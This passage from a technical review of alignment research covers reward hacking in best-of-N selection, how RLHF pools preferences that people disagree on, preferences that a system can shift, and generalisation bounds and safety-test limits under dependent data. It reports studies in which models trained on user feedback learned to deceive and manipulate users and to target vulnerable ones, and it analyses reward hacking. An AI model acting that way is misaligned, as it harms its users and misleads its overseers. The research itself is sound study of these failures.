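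Accuracy over all the problems still rose with N. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as the reward model, it rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192. On the problems with reward hacking, it fell from 16% to 5%. One reason for the difference is that the condition describes what happens eventually, and on many problems accuracy may not start to fall until N exceeds 8,192.

The shape of the distributions may be another reason. In 12 of the 18 cases, the wrong answers' scores were skewed towards low values. A wrong answer with a very low score increases the variance but will never be picked, so the overall variance can overstate the risk that a wrong answer scores highest.

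The researchers also turned the formula into a stopping rule that works without labels showing which answers are correct. The rule fits two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, sampling stops once N passes the estimated n*, but never before 32 answers. With the same Skywork model and a limit of 8,192 answers, this cut sampling by 28% and left overall accuracy at 39%. On the problems with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from 5% to 9%, recovering only part of the loss.

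*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the contest between safe and unsafe answers, because it changes the reward model while keeping the answers, safety filter and safety labels the same. The filter first removed the answers it judged unsafe, and a reward model then picked the best of the rest. The share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256 with one reward model, but fell to 6.8% with another.

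### One tail for all the answers

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a single tail for each question to decide how far to trust the reward model. It recommends picking the top-scoring answer when that tail is light and being more cautious when it is heavy. "Heavy" has a different meaning here than in catastrophic Goodhart, although the two lessons sound alike.

Their scores run from 0 to 1. If U is the distance between an answer's score and the maximum, they assume

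P(U ≤ u) = u^(1/κ)

and call the tail heavy when κ is large. At κ = 4, about 32% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum. At κ = 0.25, only one in 100 million does. A heavy tail in this sense means many answers crowded near the top. Under the definition used for unbounded errors, a score that cannot exceed 1 is always light-tailed, so the theorems about heavy-tailed errors do not establish this advice.

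This kind of heaviness also depends on how the reward model spaces its scores. Replacing U with U² doubles κ, but it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so best-of-N would pick the same one.

Best-of-Tails picks an answer at random, with a weight that increases with its score r:

[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

λ controls how strongly the score affects the weight. The weight grows exponentially with the score when α is near 1 and linearly when α is 2. The method sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant, and estimates κ from the highest scores. The supporting theory uses the reward model's average error over all answers and does not account for whether the answers with scores near the maximum are right or wrong.

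Suppose two questions both have κ = 4 and identical score distributions. On the first, the 32% of answers within 0.01 of the maximum score are right and all others are wrong. On the second, those 32% are wrong and all others are right. Best-of-16 is right 99.8% of the time on the first question and 0.2% on the second. A cautious rule that picks answers in proportion to their scores is right about 39% of the time on the first and 61% on the second. The cautious rule is therefore about 60 percentage points less accurate than Best-of-16 on the first question and about 60 points more accurate on the second, but Best-of-Tails would treat both questions alike because their scores are distributed identically.

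Yano and colleagues make the same point about tails that are heavy in the usual sense. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and the probability of scoring above x is 1/x² for a right answer and 1/x³ for a wrong one. Above a score of 100, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 100 to 1, so best-of-N keeps improving despite the heavy overall tail, and caution wastes good answers. Swapping the two distributions leaves the overall tail unchanged, but accuracy then falls towards zero as N grows.

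The experiments by Hsu and colleagues show that adapting to the overall tail can help in practice. They used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B to answer mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters to score the answers. As N increased from 1 to 1,024, the accuracy of best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while the accuracy of a fixed cautious rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the cautious rule and avoided best-of-N's later fall.

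Those results are averages over many questions, so they could include losses on questions where most of the highest-scoring answers are right. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their tail estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 answers and misleading when the scores have several peaks. Right and wrong answers with well-separated mean scores would produce such peaks.

### Checking the top of the ranking

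Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measure what a single score tail leaves out. They rank the answers to each question by score and let Q(u) be the share of right answers at rank u, so Q(0.99) describes answers that outscore 99% of the others. The accuracy of best-of-N is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

At N = 64, almost half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the reward model's ranking. The model can therefore rank most answers well and still fail because it misjudges a few at the top.

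Even normally distributed errors can cause this if their spread depends on quality, as in Kwa and colleagues' counterexample. Gui and colleagues prove that when the spread is largest at one level of quality, the selected answer's quality tends towards that level as N grows. They also simulated six cases in which the errors had the largest spread for the worst answers. Best-of-N got worse beyond some N in four of them, and in the case with the largest drop, it ended up worse than random selection. In one failing case, the reward model's rank accuracy was still 0.83.

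Testing a reward model on small sets of answers cannot rule out that it will fail when picking from many. If two reward models differ only in which answers they put in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their accuracies when picking the best of N answers differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For δ = 1/10,000, the difference is at most about 0.3 percentage points at N = 32, but it can reach 63 points at N = 10,000.

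On public data, failures within 32 answers were rare. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of the six, the one with Eurus-RM-7B, where it peaked at N = 2 and had dropped 5.9 points by N = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy from the second answer onwards, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. These results don't conflict with the much higher figure of 71% from Yano and colleagues, which describes what would eventually happen on individual problems if scores were normally distributed.

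Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to choose a limit on N and the other half to see whether the limit helped. The accuracy of the top-ranked answers predicted whether it would help with an AUC of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ordinary rank accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972. The spread of the top scores, which requires no correct labels, had an AUC of 0.355, with an uncertainty range that included 0.5. This analysis did not directly test Best-of-Tails, because the public data lacked the information needed to put the scores on its scale. But the results suggest that labeling a sample of answers is more useful than analyzing the scores alone more closely.

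Developers can also use labels to choose N directly. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards and finds the N at which true reward stops rising. In one of their experiments, small reward models trained on noisy preferences scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When hacking occurred, the researchers could find a threshold that kept best-of-N at its peak.

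HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point as N grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose an answer at rank u has a true reward of 1 + u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰. The average reward of the selected answer rises from 1.41 at N = 1 to 1.53 at N = 3, falls to 1.31 near N = 50, and then climbs back towards 1.5. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that the best-of-N curve has no more turns than Q, which covers this case. They also note that averaging over easy and hard questions can create extra turns even if each question has only one. An algorithm that assumes one peak could therefore settle on the wrong turning point.

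### When the answers are not separate draws

All five analyses assume that the N answers to a question are i.i.d. draws from the language model. This is close to true by design for plain best-of-N, because the same model generates each answer from the same prompt, without the other answers as input. The assumption fails when a system revises its best answer so far, or searches a tree of partial answers by expanding the ones with high scores.

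Wachi and colleagues exclude methods that repeatedly steer towards high scores from their theory. They suspect that such steering could amplify a reward model's errors more than independent sampling does, but they have not measured this. A search that builds on its highest-scoring attempts might need only a few dozen answers to reach scores that independent sampling would rarely reach in thousands. If so, a limit on the number of answers (N) that is safe for independent sampling would not be safe for the search.

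## Preference data from people who differ and change

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and a person's preferences can change, sometimes because of the AI system they are using. Models of imperfect rewards, such as the proxy-plus-error model, usually give each answer a single true utility, and the standard way of learning a reward from people's choices doesn't account for disagreement or change. If people disagree, the learned reward can rank one answer above another that people value more on average. If a system can change what people want, an objective that would be safe with fixed preferences can reward it for manipulating them.

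### From choices to a reward

Most reward models learn from choices between two answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. It gives an answer a the reward r(a), and assumes that a rater picks a over b with probability

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. The option with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

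The model therefore treats how often people choose an answer as a measure of how much better it is. This works if all the choices come from one population with the same rewards and the same amount of noise. Otherwise, a 73% win rate has several possible explanations. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the noise as a separate scale, q, and notes that only the reward gap divided by q can be inferred from choices. The gap could be 1 with q = 1, or 10 with q = 10. Or 73% of people might always pick answer a, and the other 27% always pick answer b.

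Developers usually treat the rewards as fixed too, assuming that the choices people made before a system's release still describe what they want after months of using it.

### Pooled choices as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of beating the other answers.

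The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate adjustable reward for each answer. Leaving out a small penalty on large rewards, the best fit satisfies

Σ_c [ P_fitted(a beats c) − P_observed(a beats c) ] = 0

for every answer a, where c runs over the other answers. Each answer's average win rate in the model therefore equals its average win rate in the data. A higher reward means a higher win rate in the model, so the answers that win most often get the highest rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this identity back to Zermelo, although the early versions assumed that choices really do follow the Bradley–Terry model.

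Suppose 60% of people value answer x at 1 and answer y at 0, while the other 40% value x at 0 and y at 10. If everyone picks the answer they value more, x wins 60% of the comparisons, and its learned reward is higher than y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average value is 0.6 for x and 4 for y. The choices would be the same if the minority valued y at 0.1 or 1,000.

The reversal depends on how people choose. If each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model with these values, the majority picks x only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks y. Then x wins 44% of the comparisons, and the learned reward correctly favours y. If the majority grows to 70%, x wins 51% of the comparisons and the reversal returns, even though the average value is 0.7 for x and 3 for y. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves that in cases like this the loss in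 average value can be arbitrarily large.

They also explain why noisy choices do not help more. When the differences between compared answers are normally distributed, the standard fit weights each person by the average variance of their choices. This variance is 0.25 for someone who is undecided between two answers and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same one 99% of the time, so the fit gives less weight to people who care more.

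Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which pooling is harmless. A random person's value for an answer differs from the average by some amount. If these amounts are independent across answers and have the same well-behaved distribution for each answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. The example breaks this condition because people differ far more about y than about x. No method that uses only people's choices can always recover the ranking by average value.

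### Whether the majority should win

Ranking x above y is a mistake only if the aim is to maximise average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue for that aim with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

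However, averaging requires a common scale, and we can't tell from people's choices whether one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If people could report numbers directly, they could also gain influence by exaggerating. Borda count limits how much any one person's intensity matters, though it too can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over polarising ones, and critics complain that this rewards blandness.

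With more than two answers, Borda count can also overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Borda count gives a colour one point each time someone ranks it above another colour, so red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, even though three of the five people like blue best. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cites an argument from political theory that Borda count often works well but that key normative decisions might demand majority rule.

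The winner also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. In the colour example, red leads only if green turns up more than half as often as each of the other two. If green is rarer than that, blue wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and each paraphrase is compared as a separate answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

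Many developers also replace a split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Blue wins both of its contests, so this step changes the winner from red to blue.

Real reward models can't adjust each answer's reward separately, so they can rank one answer higher even when every rater prefers the other. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this happens in some cases when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features.

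### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. In half the comparisons, raters picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction the raters had followed.

The researchers then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The researchers also tested a new method, distributional preference learning, which predicts a spread of values for each answer instead of one number. One version predicts a normal distribution, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. The cautious variants rank answers by the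 1st percentile of the predicted distribution.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
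| List of values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution on its own made the jailbreak rate worse, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. The distributions did help detect the mixture of labels. In the version that predicted normal distributions, the answer itself accounted for 89% of the variation in value with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both. These 2023 results cover only reward models, because the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot.

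*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) later identified a weakness in the normal version, which is that pairwise choices do not determine the means and variances uniquely. If x beats y 60% of the time, the mean for x could be 0.25 higher than the mean for y, with a standard deviation of either 1 for x and 0 for y, or 0 for x and 1 for y. The cautious ranking picks y in the first case and x in the second. The paper's remedy is to collect some coarse quality labels as well.

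### What choices leave out

How much average value can pooling lose? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user values answers between 0 and 1 and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter β that is larger when choices are less noisy. If each user makes one comparison, then even with unlimited users no method can guarantee more than a fraction

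(2/β) × (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β))

of the best possible average value. At β = 5, this is about 39%. For standard RLHF with no limit on how far training moves the model, the guaranteed fraction is at least the square of this, or about 16%.

A KL limit, which developers add as a safeguard, can make the loss far worse. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The fit is accurate for that answer but wrong about the two answers the model chooses between, and the loss grows exponentially with β. It is unknown whether this can happen when the compared answers come from the starting model. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do at least as well as any other permitted model when the two are compared, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the limit. These are all worst-case results,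 so they don't measure how much a typical chatbot loses.

Aouad and colleagues estimated a more typical loss by having GPT-4o-mini simulate 200 people, based on long survey interviews with real Americans. The standard fit disagreed with the average preference on 12–13% of 43,834 pairs of answers. Their sign estimator, which counts only whether the reward agrees with each choice, not by how much, cut the disagreement to about 8%. It provably recovers the average ranking if people's differences are symmetric around the average. They are not symmetric in the example of x and y, and the sign estimator would still pick x.

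Other researchers use more information than raters' choices. People tend to decide faster when they care more, and Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference, even with one choice per anonymous rater. The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide, so a hasty rater could be mistaken for one with a strong preference. Standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) find in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even minimal information about the raters helps.

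Keeping disagreement in the data can also help. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared ways of combining ratings before fine-tuning. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, taking the majority vote by 0.158, and using only unanimous cases by 0.039. Using only unanimous cases also leaves less data, which may explain part of its smaller effect. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to favour a group's preferences did not solve the problem.

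A developer could avoid pooling users' preferences by learning each user's separately. But *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that a model with this knowledge could manipulate users by gradually shifting their preferences in commercially or politically useful directions.

### Preferences that the system can change

Data can depend on what a developer deploys, for example when people's preferences change in response to a system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models such preferences by letting the reward depend on a person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

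In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he makes them, much as recommender systems trained on clicks do, and doing nothing scores zero. If Bob's preferences were fixed, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps would score −100H, and the system would never do it. Because they change, the total is

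−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

which is positive from the third step on. The objective is the same in both cases, but with changeable preferences it rewards converting Bob.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back after the first change. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than before it, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy causes the change, because the accumulated gain eventually exceeds the initial loss of reward.

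Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn that clickbait erodes trust and reduces later clicks.

The numbers also can't settle whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics with a different story can make it look desirable. A child might hate the first piano lesson, for example, and be glad of all the later ones. They compare eight objectives in total, and the other seven all have drawbacks:

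| What the system aims for | Drawback |
|---|---|
| High ratings by the person's initial preferences | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| High ratings by the person's final preferences | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays off in a single step |
| A high rating for the next step only | Makes the system less capable and still rewards clickbait |
| High ratings by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that |
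| High current ratings, without altering how preferences would have developed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| High ratings by one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to decide which preferences are right |
| A result no worse than doing nothing, by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Rules out most actions when those preferences conflict |

A system that optimizes for Bob's initial preferences gains nothing from making him easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep him one. Retraining may not help, because Bob would ask for the same thing again. The objective can even push people away from their initial preferences. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and the system would keep him at it anyway. *AI Value Alignment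 for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that, across a whole society, systems closely matched to people's past preferences become steadily more misaligned as circumstances change.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles the objective based on final preferences, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. An answer can then score higher by flattering raters or hiding information from them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

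*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. Developers would measure the shift against how those preferences would have developed under a baseline system, and the right baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of life. The limit would have to apply to each person separately, because if a system completely changed the preferences of 2% of its users and left the rest alone, the average shift would be only 2% of the maximum.

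## Generalisation bounds and test scores when data are dependent

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a model's expected error on new data, calculated from its error on a sample. The standard proof requires independent examples, because a thousand copies of one example carry no more information than the example itself. Text breaks this condition, since each word depends on the words before it. Some bounds now allow for this dependence, but the best-known ones limit the model's error in predicting what follows passages in the sample, not what follows new passages. Safety tests have a similar problem. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.03%. If the tests are really 100 groups of near-copies, that limit can rise to about 3%.

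### A bound for independent examples

Suppose a model h has a loss between 0 and Δ on every example. Let R̂(h) be its average loss on m examples and R(h) its expected loss on a new one. If someone fixes the model before drawing the examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t ) ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²)

The proof uses independence to split the expected value of an exponential of the summed losses into a product of m expected values, one for each example. This split isn't generally valid when the examples are dependent.

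Training picks the model that fits the examples, so the inequality doesn't apply directly to the model it picks. The proof gets around this by covering every model that training could have produced. Before seeing the data, we give each candidate h a share P(h), with all the shares adding up to at most one, and allow that candidate a probability of P(h)δ of exceeding its limit. Setting exp(−2mt²/Δ²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives

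R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The allowed failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for all the candidates at once, including the one that training picks. A common choice is to give larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. If a model compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then roughly 0.69C, so more compressible models have tighter bounds.

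*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent may consult the validation data without limit, but it must report its findings in a short message, which a fixed procedure turns into a model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 20 tokens, there are at most 50,000²¹ messages. For 10,000 independent validation examples and δ = 0.05, the model's true error rate is then at most 11 percentage points above its validation error. If those examples are 100 groups of 100 identical copies, only 100 are independent and the margin grows to 107 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

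### Counting documents

A language model's training loss is an average over tokens, which are not independent. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by counting each document as one example. They measured loss in bits per token, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Guessing uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so any bound above that is vacuous.

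There are far fewer documents than tokens, so m is small and the model has to be extremely compressible for the bound to be useful. For an ordinary GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the bound was a useless 70.76 bits. Lotfi and colleagues then trained a version in which at most 200,000 adjustable numbers determined all the weights. This lowered the bound to 12.12 bits and guaranteed that the model's top guess for the next token would be wrong at most 96.4% of the time. Larger versions, with up to 849 million parameters, also had bounds of about 12 bits.

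These were the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but they applied to poor models. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its measured loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model.

Whether the documents are independent depends on the sampling method. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, random draws from a fixed collection are independent even if everything in the collection is similar. But the guarantee then covers only further draws from that collection. To extend it to new documents from the web, one must also assume that the documents in the collection arose independently, which is doubtful when websites copy from one another.

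### Counting tokens

If documents have 1,000 tokens on average, counting tokens instead of documents makes the sample size m 1,000 times larger and the penalty about 32 times smaller for the same model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to count tokens without assuming that they are independent.

For each token i, let Zᵢ be the model's expected loss on the next token, given the actual text so far, minus its loss on the token that came next. Whatever the earlier tokens were, the average of Zᵢ given those tokens is zero. The running total of such terms is called a martingale. The proof starts from the last token and works backwards. With the earlier tokens held fixed, the last term contributes a limited factor to the expected exponential, then the second-to-last term does, and so on. This yields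 Azuma's inequality, which has the same form as Hoeffding's but doesn't need independence. The bound becomes

(1/m) Σᵢ E[ loss on token i | the tokens before i ] ≤ training loss + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

where m is now the number of tokens. For the ordinary 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with its weights rounded, this gave 7.61 bits. The argument also worked for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which write good text, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens and weights rounded to two bits each:

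| Model | Bound on loss, bits per token | Bound on top-guess error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the weakest bound because it takes the most bits to describe. At two bits per weight, the penalty is about 6% of the loss range Δ for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for the 70-billion one.

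The left side of the token bound is the model's loss averaged over the tokens that might have come next in each context in the sample, so it isn't the expected loss on new text. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to different contexts.

A token bound and a document bound can give very different guarantees. Suppose half the books in a library are in English and half are in French, and the sample is one English book of a million tokens. The token bound holds with m = 1,000,000 and might show that a model predicts well after the passages in that book. But the next book has an even chance of being in French, and the model may know no French. A document bound would count the sample as one example and correctly guarantee nothing about the next book. Similarly, a token bound doesn't limit what a model does after a trigger phrase that never occurs in the sample.

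Some evidence suggests that the token quantity is still informative. Lotfi and colleagues estimated it for GPT-2 models by having LLaMA2-7B propose alternative next tokens, and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other language tasks. However, they compared only four model sizes, and larger models do better on most measures, so a high correlation was likely anyway. The quantity fits some uses exactly, such as antibody design, where biologists often start from known sequences and ask a model for changes, so the contexts they care about can be ones from the training data.

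### Tighter bounds in 2025 and 2026

Later work has made the token bound much tighter without changing what it measures. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used the fact that a better model's loss varies less from token to token. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at points in training where each model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. In their worked example, with three bits per parameter, the bound guarantees that the generalisation gap is at most about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound allows for a loss nearly twice as high. Their bounds get tighter as models grow, if the training data grow in proportion.

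*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter way to describe a model. A student model generates candidate training data, a teacher model picks which candidates the student trains on, and the description records only the picks. When the two models nearly agree, recording a pick takes very few bits, however many parameters the student has. The method needs about one bit per parameter for models trained with the best balance of size and data. It gives the tightest generalisation bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, even compared with a hypothetical method that rounds each parameter to four bits without damaging the model.

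These guarantees apply to the compressed model, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the earlier language-model bounds may not hold for the original models. In Qiu and colleagues' method, the guarantee covers the student, while the model trained on real data is typically the teacher. Some recent work still assumes independence. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by how many concepts a model uses from a larger pool, but its theorem requires independent draws.

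### Assuming that text forgets its past

Another approach bounds the error on new sequences and assumes limited memory instead of independence. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current state, which for text could be the last few tokens. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly affects which state the chain is in.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, assume N independent sequences of T tokens, each from a Markov process with finite memory. Their bound on the average gap between test and training loss is proportional to

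√( τI / 2NT )

where I measures how much information the trained model contains about its training data, and τ grows with the mixing time. In effect, dependence shrinks the sample from NT tokens to NT/τ. At τ = 100, a million tokens count as 10,000. If a document never forgets its beginning, τ is at least as large as T, and the effective sample is no larger than the number of documents.

An earlier analysis, *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024), describes the dependence with a mixing matrix, whose norm is 1 for independent data and larger for data that mix slowly. The norm multiplies the penalty, so a norm of 10 means the same guarantee requires 100 times as much data. The analysis also assumes that every token has at least some fixed probability c₀ of coming next, whatever the text so far. Its theorem has no term for the number of candidate models,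 so as stated it covers a model fixed in advance, not one chosen to fit the same data.

Zekri and colleagues tested a related bound by giving language models sequences from artificial Markov chains. Chains that mixed slowly were harder to learn, especially from fewer than about 20 observations. The error of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B fell roughly as one over the square root of the sequence length, as predicted, but the older Llama 2 models deviated from this rate. The sequences were generated to satisfy the Markov assumption, so the test doesn't show that natural text satisfies it.

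*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, June 2026) gives a bound that allows for one kind of long memory. It assumes that documents are independent and that each has its own hidden context. In a document about friends meeting in a bar, for example, "beer" remains a likely word long after the bar was mentioned. Given the hidden context, the next token depends on a fixed number of recent tokens. The theorem considers only the last token of each document, so n documents provide n independent prediction problems.

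Natural text probably doesn't have short memory in the sense these proofs need. A character in a novel can return after 200 pages, and a French document stays French to the end. When Kavian and colleagues trained models on simple children's stories with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens, test loss kept falling as the context grew over most of that range. For temperature readings from an electrical transformer, by contrast, history beyond about 24 hours brought no clear improvement. In chains that mix, dependence on the past decays exponentially, whereas the document-level signal that Luo and colleagues measured in language models' activations decayed only as a power of the distance.

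Most of the average loss may still depend on nearby words. When Lotfi and colleagues let GPT-2 see only the previous four tokens, the bound was 7.9 bits, compared with 7.6 for 1,024 tokens. But the loss on the few tokens that depend on something much earlier, such as an instruction at the start of a long conversation, may have little effect on the average.

The minimum-probability assumption is less of a problem for Zekri and colleagues' bound, because c₀ can be tiny and the bound depends only on its logarithm. Kong and colleagues make a stricter assumption, which limits how much more likely one token can be than another. They acknowledge that real probabilities vary by orders of magnitude more than this allows, and describe their model as a starting point for analysis, not a way to generate text.

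### Safety tests with no failures

If a model fails each of n independent tests with probability p, it passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, with 95% confidence, on the failure rate of a model that passes every test. For 10,000 tests, the limit is about 0.03%.

Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and paraphrases each one 100 times. If the model always treats paraphrases of a scenario alike, there are really only 100 tests, and the limit stays at about 3% however many paraphrases the tester adds.

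Most cases lie in between, and knowing the correlation within a group isn't enough to find the limit. The second and third rows of this table both have a correlation of 0.1 between any two prompts from the same scenario:

| How results for one scenario are related | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 are independent | 0.03% |
| One time in ten, all 100 share a single result; otherwise they are independent | 0.033% |
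| Each scenario has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution | 0.13% |
| All 100 always share a single result | 3% |

In the second row, about 9,000 of the prompts are still independent tests, so the limit hardly changes. In the third row, failures occur mostly in a few kinds of scenario, and the tester's 100 may include none of them.

A common shortcut is to apply the formula for the effective number of independent judges to the 100 prompts in each scenario. At a correlation of 0.1, each scenario's prompts count as about 9 independent tests, and the whole set counts as 917. This gives a limit of 0.33%, which is too high for both of the middle rows. The formula describes the uncertainty of an average score, which isn't enough to determine the probability of seeing no failures. Without evidence about how failures cluster, the cautious choice is to count each scenario as one test.

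If the tester draws prompts at random from a large log of real use, the draws are independent even if the log contains many near-copies, so the 0.03% limit holds for the log as a whole. It holds for future use only if future prompts resemble those in the log.

### Error bars and repeated runs

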